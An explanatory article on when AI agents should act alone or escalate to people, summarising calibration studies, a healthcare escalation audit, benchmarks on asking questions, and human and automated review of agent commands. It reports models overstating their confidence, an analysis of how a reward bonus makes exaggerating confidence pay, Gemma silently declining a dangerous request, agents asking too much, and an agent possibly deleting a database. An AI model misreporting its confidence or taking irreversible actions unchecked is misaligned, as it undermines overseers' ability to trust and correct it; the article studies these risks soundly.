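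The right threshold for acting depends on how bad a mistake is compared with asking, as in the choice between two storage volumes. If a wrong action is four times as bad as asking a person, and the person always decides correctly, the model should ask when its chance of being right is below 75%. A model that overestimates this chance by ten percentage points will act when its true chance is as low as 65%.

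The researchers told each model how reliable a simple prediction was in the case at hand, for instance that lenders approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. They then estimated the prediction accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. This was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano, and 56% and 81% for two sizes of Qwen3.5. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, the estimate was above 100%, which means they tended to escalate even when the prediction was almost certain to be right.

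The test's instructions didn't specify how bad a mistake would be, so none of these thresholds was wrong. But if a company replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini and kept the same instructions, its system would act much more readily.

The researchers then left out the reliability figure and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. The models were overconfident in 66% of 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated overall, with an inferred estimate of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%. But for particular types of case, its inferred estimate ranged from 38 points too low, for some loans, to 27 points too high, for some Wikipedia comments. These estimates are indirect, because the researchers never asked the models to state their confidence.

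Telling a model that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating helped most when the model also reasoned at length. With that information, Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly between acting and escalating 64% of the time without long reasoning and 79% of the time with it. GPT-5-mini improved from 76% to 87% with more reasoning.

Fine-tuning worked better still. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that used the stated accuracy to calculate the expected loss from acting, then compared it with the loss from escalating. The model then chose correctly almost every time, even on the film task, which they had left out of training. But the training did not teach it to judge its own accuracy. When the researchers removed the stated figure, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and chose correctly about 84% of the time. It chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time when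 a mistake was four times as bad as escalating, where the exact figure mattered most.

### When the information changes

*Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models on 400 simulated episodes of healthcare work based on 40 scenarios. Some episodes gave complete information. Others lacked an important fact, included an outdated summary, contained a contradiction or revealed a warning sign after the request. The model could answer, ask for clarification, decline or escalate. For example, it should process a routine request for thyroid medicine, ask for the dose if it is missing, and escalate if the patient reports palpitations, tremor and weight loss after the request.

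The instructions told the models to look for these problems and warned that missing a necessary escalation was worse than escalating unnecessarily. The table gives results for 320 test episodes, 100 of which called for escalation. The last column shows how well the models' stated confidence separated right decisions from wrong ones.

| Model | Right with complete information | Right with contradictory information | Necessary escalations missed | AUROC of confidence |
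|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 91% | 0% | 97% | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70% | 41% | 90% | 0.70 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 53% | 84% | 48% | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-4B | 91% | 12% | 46% | 0.77 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97% | 78% | 32% | 0.67 |

A developer who tested Qwen3-4B only on complete information would not have learned how badly it handled contradictions. Gemma did better with contradictions than without them because it tended to ask questions regardless of the input.

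The models' stated confidence was of little use for deciding when to escalate. It averaged 83% to 95% and hardly differed between right and wrong decisions. Zheng and colleagues used 80 separate episodes to look for a confidence threshold below which each model should escalate, but none improved on the models' own choices. A larger set of episodes might have revealed a weak benefit.

Some models recognised the danger but chose the wrong action. Gemma received a request to give a patient potassium, although a newer test suggested the patient's level was already high. It identified the risk, then declined the request with 95% confidence and alerted nobody. Llama asked for clarification in 70% of the episodes that called for escalation.

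These miss rates don't show how leading models would behave in a hospital. One researcher decided which actions were right, and no clinician checked those decisions. In 20 of the 100 episodes that called for escalation, another action was also acceptable, so some of the misses may have been reasonable choices.

Zheng and colleagues also wrote a program that searched each episode for phrases suggesting contradictions, missing facts or dangerous symptoms. Combined with the model's confidence, it reduced missed escalations to between 12% and 24%, while escalating 7% to 17% of the episodes that didn't need it. The program generally did as well or better without using confidence. But it was brittle, recognising all 30 test phrases and none of their paraphrases. For example, it detected "shortness of breath" but not "dyspnea", the medical term. It also flagged "pharmacy, lot number" as a numb arm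 because those words contain "arm" and "numb".

### Newer models ask better questions

Leading models have become much better at asking for missing information. Agents can rarely solve the *HiL-Bench* tasks without asking a simulated colleague for the missing details. In Scale Labs' ranking in early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 scored 80 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77, compared with 38 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 10 for GPT-5.4. The scores appear to be the percentage of tasks solved.

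This is good evidence that newer agents can notice what they lack, at least when their instructions say that a knowledgeable colleague is available. The result may not carry over fully to new work, because two-thirds of the tasks are public and developers could train on them. The score also doesn't show how many unnecessary questions an agent asked. In the original tests, only 26% of Claude Opus 4.6's questions on software tasks concerned a real gap (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026).

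They also found that an agent often has to start work before it can tell what to ask. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in database tasks when it could explore the database, but 11% when it saw only the request. A system that decides whether to defer before starting would therefore miss many cases where it needs help.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that in everyday use, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests some awareness of difficulty, but Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. Users quoted in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) complained about agents that failed to ask and agents that asked too much.

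### Conditions for trusting a self-assessment

If a system's self-assessment decides whether it acts, the assessment has to distinguish failures from successes in cases where a mistake would be serious. To test this, a developer could collect such cases and count how many of the system's failures the assessment flags. Even if the assessment missed none, the developer would need 29 independent failures to show, with 95% confidence, that it catches more than 90% of them. If the system fails on 1% of such cases, finding 29 failures would take about 2,900 cases.

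Current evidence on coding falls well short of this. In Kaddour and colleagues' tests, accepting every software repair that a reviewing model rated at 70% or higher would have let through 72% of the failed repairs after an ordinary review, and 45% after a review that searched for bugs first. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues found that a large record of graded past attempts can improve a model's estimates. However, severe failures are usually too rare to fill such a record.

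The assessment also has to keep working when the cases change. A developer can test this by fixing the threshold, moving the system to another hospital or codebase, and counting the missed failures again. Zheng and colleagues' program did badly on this kind of test, missing up to half of the necessary escalations when they tuned it on three types of healthcare task and used it on the fourth. Training in asking questions has transferred better. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model only on database tasks, and it also asked better questions on software tasks. But both kinds of task had similar gaps planted in them, so the change was fairly mild. Formal error bounds don't remove the need for such tests, since most assume that new cases resemble the old ones.

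An accurate assessment is no use if the system doesn't act on it, as happened with the agents that kept querying a broken search tool. Researchers can test whether an assessment affects the action by changing the assessment while keeping the case the same, then seeing whether the action changes. Kumaran and colleagues did this by altering Gemma's internal activity. They also found that models' stated confidence helped predict when the models would decline to answer, even after accounting for token probabilities, although it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. So an assessment can influence what a model does without being very accurate.

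A developer can ensure that a model acts on its own assessment by giving the decision to a separate program. In *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems*, Sun (2026) tested this with a small IBM model that had to schedule meetings from incomplete requests. When all four necessary details were missing, the model succeeded 10% of the time if it decided for itself whether to ask for them. It always succeeded when it only reported whether it had every detail and a fixed rule made it ask if it didn't.

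Separating the two steps also made mistakes easier to trace. In Sun's tests, Llama 3 8B sometimes failed even after it had correctly identified that the meeting's length was missing and the rule had correctly called for a question. The model asked for the start time, which it already had. Limiting questions to the missing details fixed this. But most jobs don't come with a list of four required details, so judging whether the information is sufficient will usually be harder.

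Finally, nothing should reward the system for reaching a particular assessment. Suppose developers train a model with the squared penalty that Damani and colleagues used, which makes it best to report its true chance of success, p. If they also give it a bonus b whenever its confidence reaches the threshold T, because it can then finish the task alone, exaggerating pays whenever p is below T and

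(T − p)² < b

With a threshold of 90% and a bonus of 0.01, a model that is 82% sure does best by reporting 90%. Many coding benchmarks already create a similar incentive by rewarding lucky guesses. A model that gains from handing work over has the opposite incentive. Researchers could test whether such incentives affect a model's ratings by keeping the evidence the same, changing what the model gains from a high rating, and seeing whether the rating changes. None of the experiments described here did this with ratings that decided whether an agent could act.

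No system described here has passed all four tests on work with serious consequences. Even a system that passed them might behave differently in use than it did in testing.

### The burden on reviewers

Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases and would get 100 of them wrong. Its self-assessment flags 90% of the errors and 10% of the correct cases. The system defers these 1,080 cases to a person, of which 90 are errors and 990 are correct, and the other ten errors get through. At five minutes each, the reviews take 90 hours, and the reviewer finds a mistake in only one case in 12.

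The assessment in this example is very good, with an AUROC of about 0.97 if confidence follows bell-shaped distributions of equal width. On the same assumption, an assessment with an AUROC of 0.77, the highest in the table above, would have to flag about 59% of the correct cases to catch 90% of the errors, resulting in nearly 6,000 deferrals.

A stricter threshold would reduce the number of deferrals. If the better assessment flagged only 1% of the correct cases, it would still catch about 59 errors, with 158 deferrals in total. The original threshold catches 31 more errors but adds 922 deferrals, so it is worth using only if an error is worse than about 30 deferrals.

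These figures assume that the reviewer catches every error sent to them. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, as reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The testers approved or rejected commands from a coding agent, one of which was clearly dangerous. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. If reviewers caught only 13.6% of the 90 flagged errors, 88 of the original 100 would remain.

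The testers weren't working on their own projects, and people may pay more attention when one case in 12 is wrong than when nearly all are harmless. But Claude Code's real users approve 97% of such requests. They reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them before it starts work, which suggests that people review more carefully when they make fewer, larger decisions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns that people may also rubber-stamp a recommendation when an agent presents it confidently.

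Some reviewers are less capable than the system they check. In the example, a reviewer who corrected all 90 flagged errors but wrongly overturned one in 11 of the correct decisions would add 90 new errors, leaving the total at 100. Suppose a wrong action is 20 times as bad as a deferral. If the reviewer is always right, the system should act alone above 95% confidence. If the reviewer is right only 90% of the time and their mistakes are as harmful as the system's, the threshold falls to 85%.

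The timing of a handover also matters. In August 2024, Alibaba let an AI system handle some of its customer service chats while workers supervised. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that 65% of these chats were handed to a person. A monitoring program or the worker triggered the handover, not the AI's own confidence. When the program detected a problem the AI couldn't solve, the chats took 19% longer than similar ones that people handled throughout, but customers rated them about as highly. When it triggered a handover because the customer was frustrated, ratings were 0.93 points lower on a five-point scale.

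The handovers to deal with customers' frustration came later in the conversation, and the workers who took over sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions. These customers may have been harder to help anyway, since the researchers compared similar chats but couldn't assign frustration at random. Still, a system that defers only when its failure is obvious may leave the person who takes over too little opportunity to fix the problem.

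Even an agent that judges itself perfectly can't always tell when to interrupt someone. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person's attention. An agent with other work to do may do better by asking early, because it can keep working until the answer arrives. Which question the person should answer first depends on what all the agents need. In 864 simulated cases, coordinating the questions reduced the total penalty for delays, searches and interruptions by 18% to 31% on average compared with three common rules. The model assumes that the person always answers correctly, so it doesn't cover bad advice.

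### How much should the agent decide?

Scale AI, the company behind *HiL-Bench*, calls knowing when to stop and ask the defining skill of a reliable agent. Some information exists only in people's heads, and often only the agent can notice that it needs that information. Shaikh goes further and uses a model's estimate of its own success to decide when it hands over a task, though to a larger model rather than to a person. Letting the agent decide suits work such as drafting a document or writing code that someone will test, where a wrong decision wastes some time but does little other harm. *HiL-Bench* supports this for that kind of work, since an agent that fails to ask in the benchmark only fails the task.

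*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* treats an agent's judgement as one safeguard among several, alongside permissions and human oversight. Other safeguards can catch mistakes that the agent makes with high confidence. In the example with 10,000 cases, a second check that caught nine of the ten unflagged errors would leave one. A check with the same blind spots as the agent would leave all ten. Running a test or checking that a backup exists is therefore likely to add more than a review by a similar model.

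Anthropic's automated check, a separate program that reviews each command, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. Anthropic sells the product and ran the comparison, but the difference from 13.6% is large enough to suggest that an automated check can sometimes protect users better than a tired person can. Even so, Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

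Others think an AI's confidence should not be enough for it to act alone when the harm could be severe. Kaddour and colleagues conclude that the overconfidence they found is a reason to keep human oversight, especially for high-stakes decisions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule that an agent must escalate if its confidence is too low, the action is irreversible or the action would exceed a spending limit. Under this rule, an agent that is 99.9% confident must still ask before deleting a database.

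This rule makes sense because the confidence an agent would need to act alone is hard to verify. If losing a database is 10,000 times as bad as interrupting a colleague, the agent should act alone only above 99.99% confidence, and confirming an error rate that low takes about 30,000 error-free cases. Asking a person is also practical if irreversible actions are rare. Anthropic estimated that they made up 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface for developers, although it relied on Claude to classify the actions.

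The rule can fail if the person approves the deletion without looking, and in an emergency, waiting for approval could itself cause permanent harm. The agent may also fail to recognise an irreversible action, as may have happened at PocketOS, so the storage service should require the confirmation and show the person what the command would destroy. The service could also keep deleted data for a week, which would make mistakes easier to undo and let the agent safely make more of these decisions by itself.
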